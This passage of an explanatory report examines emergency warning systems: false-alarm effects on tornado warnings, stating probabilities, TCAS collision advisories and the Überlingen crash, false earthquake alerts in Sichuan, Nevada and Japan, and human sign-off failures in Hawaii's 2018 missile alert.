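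Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution. Only about 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part. The false-alarm ratio also varied between counties rather than between people, so the result depends more on the 17 counties than on the 804 individuals, and a few unusual counties could have produced it.

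Lim and colleagues did not find the same link. In the summer of 2016, they surveyed more than 4,000 people online in 12 south-eastern states and matched their answers to five years of county records. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a tornado alert. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were those who thought alerts were more accurate. This is puzzling unless both groups pay more attention to the weather.

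Although this result relies on respondents' memories, the larger sample gives it more weight. But the average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 87 per cent, and for nearly a third of respondents it was 100 per cent. If people lose most of their trust by the time three-quarters of warnings are false, a survey in places where nearly all of them are false would find little further loss. In that case, both surveys' findings could be accurate for the people they sampled.

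Studies of other hazards mostly support the sceptics. Trainor and colleagues cite research on hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. LeClerc reports that most people who have evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. But a hurricane gives days of notice and visible evidence that the storm exists, so an unnecessary evacuation may not seem like a false alarm. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) takes the opposite view of warnings in general, stating that those for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio have become less effective at triggering early action over time.

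On this evidence, *T* is probably small, but greater than zero, after a single, understandable error. A sender who expects the public to stop listening after one false alarm will set the threshold for an alarm too high and miss real threats. The evidence is much less reassuring about a system like the factory sensor, where 99 per cent of alarms are false, especially if people can see that no danger follows.

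### Why people think false alarms are rare

People's impressions of false alarms bear little relation to official records. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, respondents' estimates of how often false alarms occurred in their area had essentially no correlation with the true ratio. The estimates averaged 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, less than half of the true ratio. Trainor and colleagues found that 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale on which 1 meant "never", although most of the areas had ratios above 50 per cent.

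Some of this gap may come from the way the questions were worded. Both surveys asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. The counties in the south-eastern survey had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Even if nearly all were false, that is only two or three false alarms a year, which a resident could reasonably call infrequent.

People also have their own definitions of a false alarm. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. When Trainor and colleagues asked what the term meant, 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, including honest mistakes and deliberate lies. About 7 per cent thought of a siren test or a malfunction,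 and 2 per cent said there was no such thing as a false alarm. A resident who sees hail and a black sky may therefore think a warning was justified even though the Weather Service counts it as false.

Nobody tells the public when a tornado warning has proved false, or why, so people have to judge how common false alarms are from what they see. In surveys, people who trusted their local weather providers more tended to think false alarms were rarer. Many of the surveys followed severe storms, which may have made warnings seem more accurate than usual.

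Oddly, Trainor and colleagues found that the official false-alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but their own impression of it did not. People might lose the habit of sheltering without ever forming an opinion about accuracy, much as someone stops looking up when a car alarm goes off. The official ratio may also reflect some other difference between the counties that affects behaviour. Senders who want to know whether false alarms are reducing compliance should therefore observe what people do after an alert, because asking them about its accuracy may reveal little.

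### Explanations and near misses

A false alarm seems to do less harm if people understand why it happened. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm were more tolerant of it. The definitions of a false alarm that people gave Trainor and colleagues also suggest this, since respondents who distinguished an unlucky forecast from a careless one were thinking about blame. If an agency explains within the hour that a funnel cloud formed but never reached the ground, people have a reason to see the warning as unlucky rather than careless. The agency cannot offer that kind of explanation when someone sets off a siren by mistake.

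Explaining in advance how a system produces its warnings has been less successful. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) told some participants in a game exactly how a computer had worked out its recommendations, but found little evidence that this could replace telling people the probability of a loss. A general explanation does not help people judge whether a particular warning was reasonable.

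Respondents to the south-eastern survey reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58 per cent said that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55 per cent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 44 per cent said they would be more critical. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, but their answers suggest that the main harm of a false alarm may be a slower response to the next alarm.

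After a near miss, in which a real threat passes by, one family may conclude that the tornado almost hit them, and another that tornadoes always miss their street. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a warning, 868 said that a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, while 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. An agency that reports how close the threat came, and what damage it did where it hit, gives people less reason to conclude that they are safe.

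### Stating the probability

Advice to salt the roads looks wrong when the night stays mild, unless the message also gave the chance of freezing. If that chance was 30 per cent, a mild night was the more likely outcome. In LeClerc's experiment, among students whose computer advised salting at the correct threshold of 20 per cent, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Adding the probability helped more than reducing the number of false alarms.

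Bolton and Katok found a similar benefit in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, so paying made sense only when the loss was more than 75 per cent likely. Without a forecast, they paid in 22 per cent of the rounds in which they should have. A recommendation to pay, with no probability, raised this to 62 per cent. Showing only the probability of a loss raised it to 88 per cent, and showing both raised it to 82 per cent.

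Earlier forecasting errors explain part of the difference. The more often forecasts had been wrong, the less willing students were to take the unusual step that a new one called for, especially when they had received only recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that people lose trust when a forecaster sounds more certain than the facts allow. Recommendations alone did work slightly better when the best choice was to carry on as usual, perhaps because people need no persuading to do that.

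These results come from a game in which warnings were usually right. An urgent instruction may instead concern a threat that is unlikely but terrible, and stating the probability of such a threat can make people less likely to act. In earlier versions of the road-salting task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Similarly, a family told that there is a 2 per cent chance of a tsunami might well stay at home, even though leaving is the better choice.

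LeClerc suggests that senders in such cases compare the danger with its normal level. They could describe the same 2 per cent risk by saying, "A tsunami is hundreds of times more likely tonight than on an ordinary night." In medicine, such comparisons have led people to take more precautions, sometimes more than the risk justified. Senders could also leave out the number and, as in the earlier dam warning, tell people firmly what to do while being candid about the threat.

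### Graded alerts

A graded system sends different messages at different levels of probability. Android's earthquake alerts are also graded, with "Be Aware" and "Take Action" messages, but their levels reflect expected shaking. In the earlier illustration, a directive had a benefit of 50 if the threat was real and a total loss of 25 if it was false. A milder message, such as "be ready to leave", might have a benefit of only 10 but a loss of just 1, because few people would change their plans. Under the sending rule, the milder message is then worth sending when the threat has a probability above 9 per cent, and the directive becomes the better choice above about 38 per cent.

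With only one kind of message, the threshold was 33 per cent. The graded system therefore warns people much earlier but requires slightly stronger evidence before ordering them to move. Fewer of its directives are false, which should help preserve compliance with the message that matters most. The factory could send a technician to look when one sensor signals and evacuate the building when both do.

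The benefit depends on whether people understand the levels. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared the usual tornado warning, an outlined area on a map, with five versions that showed how likely a tornado was, two using colours and three using only numbers. Across two experiments, people understood the threat better when the warning included probabilities. But deciding what to do about a low-level alert at three in the morning is harder than understanding a map, and some people who would have left when told to leave may wait for a higher level that comes too late.

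## Systems that give instructions without human approval

A milder message such as "be ready to leave" helps only if people have time to get ready. Two aircraft on a collision course may have half a minute, and a town close to an earthquake may have a few seconds. For both dangers, engineers have built systems that detect the threat, choose an action and tell people to take it without human approval.

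A human check is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. According to *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to its member states, an aircraft's collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the standard assumptions about the response. The pilot takes up to five seconds to react, and a level aircraft needs about three more to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 20 seconds' warning, the aircraft can move about 340 feet out of the way. If somebody on the ground took ten seconds to approve the order first, it would move less than 90 feet.

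### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The order comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a unit carried on board. Aviation rules use the general name ACAS for such systems. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft within about 14 nautical miles, and their replies show how far away and how high they are. It then works out the time left rather than the distance, roughly

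time left = distance / closing speed.

Two jets eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds.

An aircraft's collision avoidance unit gives two kinds of message. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. Despite its name, a resolution advisory is an urgent instruction for avoiding that aircraft, such as "climb, climb". Resolution advisories only order vertical manoeuvres, because the unit cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing accurately enough to order a turn.

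If both aircraft carry the system, the two units have to avoid sending them the same way:

1. Each unit estimates whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance at the closest point.
2. The first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice to the other aircraft.
3. The second unit chooses the opposite direction.
4. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

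This works only if every unit follows the same rules. Four manufacturers sell the equipment, and *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* reports that all versions use the same avoidance and coordination logic.

Coordination also makes ignoring an advisory more dangerous. A pilot who does so loses the protection of their own aircraft's unit and limits the options of the other aircraft's unit. According to ICAO, the other aircraft is then less protected than if the pilot's aircraft had carried no system.

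### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation agency (BFU), uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last 50 seconds before the aircraft collided.

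| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
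| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, almost in step.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, and for a moment the descent stopped getting steeper. The crew stopped hesitating when the controller gave his second order to descend. He also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

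The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any orders. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement his company had tolerated for years, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a separate frequency. He did not know that the visual collision alert on his radar was out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller also missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.

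The controller's order came too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, but it might still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The automated advisories would probably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed its advisory. Letting a human overrule half of a coordinated system may therefore be more dangerous than relying on either the human or the system alone.

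Since 1997, ICAO had told pilots in its training guidance to follow a resolution advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions. But Germany's BFU found that the published rules as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory. Japanese investigators had already asked for stronger wording after a near-collision over Japan injured passengers and crew in January 2001. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever the controller said before, during or after them, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

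Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must report the advisory to the controller immediately, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, describes the same duty. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the previous instruction.

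### How often pilots obey

Crews do not reliably follow advisories, even though the rule is clear. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports a study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, of a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. Advisories occurred about once every 6,567 flight hours. Eight seconds after the advisory, 38 per cent of crews had followed it correctly. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had correctly followed 55 per cent after 12 seconds.

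"Followed" has a strict meaning here, which makes these figures look worse than they are. A pilot who responds in the right direction but too gently counts as not following, and the radar data can be several seconds late. So in a 2021 revision of the study, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second scoring method that allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction. Let *V* be its vertical speed in feet per minute when the order to descend arrives. After five seconds for the pilot to react and three of normal acceleration, the aircraft meets the new standard if its vertical speed is below

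*V* − (3 × 483) + 300,

although it never has to be descending faster than 1,200 feet a minute. The 300 allows for imprecise radar. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute therefore passes if its climb has slowed to about 350, even though it is still going up.

Even under this more lenient standard, at most 33 per cent of crews correctly followed orders to climb or descend, whether the researchers checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. About 40 per cent responded too weakly, and about 5 per cent went the wrong way. A prompt response matters most when an order strengthens or reverses an earlier one, but crews responded incorrectly to more than half of these orders.

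Pilots report higher compliance than the radar results show. In a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, respondents said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Part of the difference from the radar results may come from what each method counts as compliance, since a pilot who responded late or weakly would probably remember having obeyed.

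Many advisories also turn out to be unnecessary. About two-thirds are orders to level off, typically issued when two aircraft are heading quickly for altitudes 1,000 feet apart, which is a proper separation. The unit detects their speed but has no information about where the pilots intend to level off. A pilot who has that information may see little reason to hurry, much as people who have had many false alarms check before they respond.

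These figures show that obedience helps, because vertical distances at the closest point were greater when crews followed the advisory than when they did not. In 84 per cent of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so the coordinated conflicts in which disobedience is most dangerous are a minority. The study has no comparable data from before 2002, so it cannot show whether obedience has improved since Überlingen.

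### How an earthquake alert is made

Earthquake early warning systems detect the faster of two kinds of seismic wave to warn people about the slower, more damaging kind. The faster waves travel through rock at about 6 km (3.7 miles) a second and usually do little harm, while the damaging waves travel at about 3.5 km (2.2 miles) a second. Seismometers near the source pick up the first waves, and a computer combines their readings to estimate where the earthquake began and how large it is. The computer then predicts how strongly the surrounding area will shake and sends an alert to phones wherever the prediction exceeds a set level. Radio signals travel far faster than either wave, so people some distance away can receive the alert before the damaging waves reach them.

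Let *D* be a person's distance from the source in kilometres and *t* the number of seconds between the start of the earthquake and the arrival of the alert. The warning time is roughly

*D* / 3.5 − *t*.

Anyone within 3.5*t* km of the source, where *t* is the delay in seconds, gets no warning. This area includes the places where the shaking is usually strongest.

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the West Coast, sent its first message 16.3 seconds after a magnitude 5.7 earthquake began in Nevada in December 2024 (ShakeAlert, 2024). By then the damaging waves had travelled about 57 km, so Carson City, 63 km away, could have had less than two seconds' warning. If an official had needed 20 seconds to approve the message, everywhere within about 127 km would have had no warning.

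In that case, the initial magnitude estimate of 5.7 was very close to the final figure of 5.8. Early estimates can be much worse, because the earthquake may still be growing and the computer has data from only the few seismometers that the waves have reached. With so few signals, one that is faulty or misread has a large influence on the estimate.

### The Sichuan alert of 24 August 2026

A magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in China's Sichuan Province. Five seconds later, the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the estimates that the institute's network then produced.

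| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Difference from 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | +3.0 |
| 6 | 6.4 | +1.7 |
| 7 | 3.7 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| 16 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the first estimate implied ground movement about 1,000 times as large as the real earthquake's, and more than 30,000 times the energy. Two seconds later the network was underestimating the earthquake, and its estimate settled at 3.9 without ever reaching the right figure.

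Waiting two more seconds would have prevented this false alert, but in every real earthquake it would nearly double the area that gets no warning, because the damaging waves travel 17.5 km in five seconds and 24.5 km in seven. A more selective rule might hold back only estimates that look implausible, such as a very large magnitude based on very little data. However, it could also hold back the alert for a great earthquake, which would look implausible too.

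The institute apologised and promised to investigate. It also said that some error is unavoidable when a system has to estimate an earthquake's size before the earthquake has ended. This explains moderate errors, but a three-point error is large enough to suggest a fault as well.

### An earthquake that never happened

The Sichuan alert concerned a real earthquake, but on 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the alert, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025).

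ShakeAlert has a safeguard against this kind of error. According to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), it sends an alert only if at least four sensors, about 20 km apart, report shaking. This time five did. In USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the agency gave its preliminary findings:

- Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centres.
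- A fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer.
- A fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

Other checks in the software should have rejected these signals but did not. The agency temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations and began changing how the software recognises false readings.

The rule of four sensors gives strong protection only if the sensors fail independently. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each station gives a false reading in one minute out of 1,000. Four particular stations would all do so in the same minute once in a trillion minutes, or about every two million years. Now suppose that three of them share a communications link that fails in one minute out of 1,000, causing false readings from all three. A link failure and a false reading from the fourth station would then satisfy the rule, and the two would coincide about once in a million minutes, or every two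 years. In Nevada, three of the five bad readings had a common cause, so the system counted one fault as three separate detections.

People monitor ShakeAlert around the clock, but they check an alert only after it has gone out. In this case they quickly found the error and removed the earthquake from the agency's website. Checking afterwards avoids delaying the warning and still lets people withdraw a false one. The withdrawal comes too late for someone who has already taken cover under a desk, but that person has lost very little.

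### Two defects in Japan

At 12:40 pm on 16 October 2026, Japan's warning system announced a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any ever recorded by instruments, near the Kuril Islands, north-east of Hokkaido. The alert predicted shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that the real earthquake was magnitude 6.9, about 160 km underground off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The strongest shaking in Japan measured 1 on that scale. The Japan Meteorological Agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes.

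News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency traced the error to two defects. The system should use the same location to calculate an earthquake's magnitude and the expected shaking, but a programming error allowed it to use two different ones. Separately, a mistake during a system update caused the magnitude calculation to include earthquake sources far from the observation stations, which it should have excluded.

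Using two locations is dangerous because a magnitude is a seismometer reading corrected for distance. The same small tremor can come from a minor earthquake nearby or a very large one far away. If a program calculates the magnitude using a distant location and then predicts shaking using a close one, it will predict catastrophic shaking from a weak signal.

A simple limit on the software's estimates might have prevented this error. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether an estimate exceeds anything ever recorded, so a plausibility check need not involve a person or a delay. More seismometers would not have helped, because the fault was in the software that processed all their readings. The agency completed its repairs on 17 November.

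### The earthquakes that Google underestimated in Turkey

An underestimate can do far more harm than a false alert. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, Google's Android alert system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Google told the BBC in July 2025 that it had sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts for that earthquake, although about ten million people were close enough to have received one. Some of them could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. About half a million people, many of whom would have been asleep, got the milder "Be Aware" message, which does not override a phone's silent setting.

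Google's engineers then changed the detection algorithm and ran it on data from the same earthquake. The new version generated ten million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" messages. That is encouraging, but engineers who know the right answer can adjust an algorithm until it gives that answer, so its performance in later earthquakes is better evidence.

Failures to alert people matter most where there is no other warning. Boone and Rodriguez (2026), in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*, note that Android alerts reach people in countries such as Venezuela, which has no national system. Missed alerts are also harder to notice than false ones, because people whose phones stayed silent during an earthquake may not know that an alert was possible.

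### What "accuracy" counts

A warning system's record can be excellent or poor, depending on how it is judged. ShakeAlert's record is very good on the most basic measure, whether there was an earthquake at all. The Nevada alert was its first for a non-existent earthquake since its public alerts began in October 2019, according to Graff. Google's engineers reported in *Science* in 2025 that Android had sent alerts for 1,279 events up to March 2024, of which three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third.

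Judging an earthquake's size correctly is a harder test for the system. The headline of Phelan (2026), *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate*, comes from research on earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 and above. The 30 per cent is ShakeAlert's precision, which normally means that when the system put an earthquake in this class, it was right three times in ten. It does not mean that 70 per cent of alerts were for earthquakes that never happened. An experimental method that detects vibrations in fibre-optic cables achieved 79 per cent from the first four seconds of data. Theresa Sawi and her colleagues tested it on cables between two towns in northern California, so results may differ elsewhere.

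People who receive an earthquake alert care most about whether the ground shook. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in northern California. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that well over a million people received alerts and that most people in the Bay Area felt nothing. ShakeAlert had detected a real earthquake, but many recipients could reasonably call the alert a false alarm. Its operations lead, Robert de Groot, acknowledged to KQED in 2025 that the system had sometimes alerted more people than it should have.

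Much of this over-alerting is deliberate. The alert threshold in June was "weak" predicted shaking, which feels like a passing truck and which many people do not notice. De Groot explained that a low threshold gives people near the epicentre more time. As an earthquake grows, the predicted shaking in a given town may reach "weak" several seconds before it reaches "strong", and a system that waits for "strong" loses those seconds. The low threshold also means that many more people receive an alert and feel nothing.

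Alert thresholds also depend on how the alert is delivered. Federal wireless alerts require an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0 and go only to areas where the system predicts "light" shaking or more, one step above "weak", according to ShakeAlert (2025). Phone makers set their own thresholds, so one person may receive an alert when another in the same room does not.

The low threshold makes sense under the sending rule, since taking cover takes little effort. De Groot also considers an unnecessary alert good practice for a major earthquake. That is plausible if people drop and take cover, but those who read the message and carry on may be practising the wrong response.

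### What makes these commands tolerable

Both technologies can issue only a few instructions. TCAS can order a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed, and its designers have ruled out these orders in situations where they would be dangerous. The system gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground, and terrain warnings take priority over TCAS advisories. Engineers can test every order against a wide range of encounters before pilots receive it.

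An earthquake alert gives the same instruction for a magnitude 5 as for a magnitude 8, regardless of exactly where the earthquake began. The errors in Sichuan, Nevada and Japan therefore produced unnecessary instructions but not wrong ones. But an evacuation order has to name a direction or a destination, so an error about a fire's location can send people towards the fire.

The actions also do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary. An aircraft that levels off needlessly returns to its course, and someone who takes cover needlessly loses a minute. Obeying therefore makes sense even when a real threat is very unlikely. But the harm stays small only if people follow the instructions. Someone who runs down a staircase instead of getting under a table can be badly hurt during a false alert. False alerts are also more disruptive when other machines respond to them, as in Japan, where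 the same alerts can trigger emergency precautions on trains.

Independent evidence is harder to get. TCAS uses its own radio link instead of the controller's radar, so it still worked at Überlingen when the equipment in Zurich did not. But it depends on each aircraft reporting its altitude correctly, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. A second seismometer protects against a broken instrument but not against faulty software or the failure of a shared data link.

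Operators have mostly been open about false earthquake alerts. ShakeAlert created a summary of the Nevada alert five minutes after sending it, and USGS published a preliminary list of causes within six weeks. Japan's agency explained the two defects in its system in about a month. Google, however, took more than two years to explain its underestimate in Turkey. Such reports let outsiders judge whether an error was bad luck or bad design, and help other operators look for the same faults. Aviation is less open about ordinary disobedience by pilots than about accidents. Airlines hold flight recordings that would show exactly how their pilots respond, but they typically do not share the results, so EUROCONTROL had to rely on less precise radar data.

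Airline pilots study TCAS, practise responding to it and have to demonstrate their skill in regular checks. This training is supposed to let them respond without having to think, but most still do not correctly follow an order to climb or descend. Part of the reason may be that they practise the wrong cases. *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30 per cent of the time. It also found that about 5 per cent of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Members of the public have far less preparation, and most people in the Japanese surveys did not take cover.

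If training cannot make people respond quickly enough, designers can automate the response too. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that links TCAS to the autopilot to help the crew fly the manoeuvre correctly. The autopilot link removes much of the delay and hesitation that the radar study measured, but a wrong advisory could then move the aircraft before a pilot has time to doubt it.

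## What human sign-off catches and what it misses

Human sign-off gives someone a chance to catch a wrong instruction before it goes out, whereas an autopilot that flies an avoidance manoeuvre by itself leaves the crew little chance to do so. Sign-off also adds some delay, which is worth accepting only if the person stops enough errors. In Hawaii in 2018 and Washington State in 2026, people sent false alerts themselves. At a Maryland school in 2025, people caught a machine's mistake, but armed police still came.

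### The missile drill in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to "seek immediate shelter" and said it was not a drill. State officials first said that an employee doing a routine test had hit the live alert button, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). Investigators later found that the employee had probably meant to send the alert.

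*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's preliminary findings. During a shift change, the midnight supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency decided to run a surprise missile drill for the incoming staff. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle departed from the script and included the sentence "this is not a drill".

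Three officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. He picked the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test version. A confirmation prompt asked whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert", and he clicked "yes". A prompt like this can catch an accidental click, but it won't stop someone who believes a missile is coming.

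The evidence for his belief is mainly his own statement. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said the agency's staff could not fully judge his credibility, although he had correctly remembered the stray sentence. The FCC's final report accepted his account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that everyone else in the room had clearly heard the word "exercise".

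The employee who sent the alert did not need anyone else's approval. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's sign-off "would have prevented the false alert", because only one employee thought the event was real. That is likely, but it depends on what the second officer would have seen. An officer who knew about the drill would have expected a test message. The software used the same confirmation wording for tests and live alerts, and did not show the text again before sending, so the officer might have approved a live alert thinking it was a test. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the "Real World" missile alert and a supervisor's password to enforce the second confirmation.

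No one could stop the message after the officer clicked. Carriers and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds, and McGinnis explained that neither national system lets them question an alert. FEMA could not have stopped it either. *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), an inspection by the DHS inspector general, reports that FEMA's staff see every alert in a log but cannot tell which ones are mistakes.

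### Thirty-eight minutes to a correction

The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to tell everyone who had received it. Wiley gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:08 | The sender's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert was live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
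| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but sends no new message |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts the notice, late because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction by phone alert and broadcast |
| 8:30 | Staff reach FEMA and agree within 45 seconds on the type of message to use |
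| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

Even the cancellation at 8:12 needed a second person. According to Oliveira, when a supervisor told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, the officer sat without responding until a colleague took over his mouse.

The investigations disagree about FEMA's part in the delay. Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA. Agency staff told DHS OIG that they knew they did not need permission, but thought it prudent to ask which type of message to send. The calls explain little of the delay, since only about five minutes passed between the first attempt to reach FEMA, at 8:26, and the start of work on the correction. But if staff believed that FEMA had to agree, that could explain why nobody began drafting the correction earlier.

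The lack of a prepared correction probably mattered more. Warning staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it contained no step for a false alert, so the drills did not teach them how to retract one. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" section. Oliveira concluded that the long delay would not have happened if the agency had written that section in the previous two months.

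### What people in Hawaii did

Researchers who asked people what they had done mostly found checking and confusion, although McGinnis and the federal inspectors both wrote of "widespread panic". In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers they recruited through social media and email. Most looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*. This behavior, known as milling, follows most public warnings, but this message had told people to take shelter at once, and a real missile might have left them only 12 to 20 minutes.

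In *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, Gissing and Avci (2018) analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the alert, and counted 136 as having taken protective action. That count includes people who called or texted others, even if only to express their feelings. Forty-three people tried to shelter in the building they were in, 15 tried to leave for shelter elsewhere and 12 left an open space, for a total of at most 70. Journalists also tend to quote people with dramatic stories, so the sample doesn't represent the whole state.

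People checked the alert against social media, websites and television, and 16 interviewees listened for sirens. Four people did nothing because they heard no sirens and concluded that the alert was false. Their reasoning was sound, since a real attack should have set off sirens too, but they would have been wrong if the sirens had been broken during a real attack.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) covers 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before Hawaii's false missile alert was corrected and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after. Early tweets expressed fear, passed on the alert or asked whether it was real. Later ones blamed the agency, questioned whether anyone could trust the next alert, and complained that people did not know how to shelter from a missile. Some of the people tweeting were apparently not in Hawaii, including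 one who asked readers to "imagine waking up" to such a message. In interviews on the islands two days later, a University of Delaware researcher also found that people had been unsure where to shelter or whether to fetch their children from school. Almost nobody used the word "panic".

The loss of trust seems to have been uneven. Respondents told DeYoung and colleagues that they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. If that holds, a false alarm mainly reduces trust in the next alert of the same kind.

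### The Washington sirens

Hawaii's error came from one person acting alone, but Washington's rules already called for more than one. The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026) reports that at least two staff at the state's warning centre are expected to read each tsunami bulletin together before deciding whether to sound the sirens.

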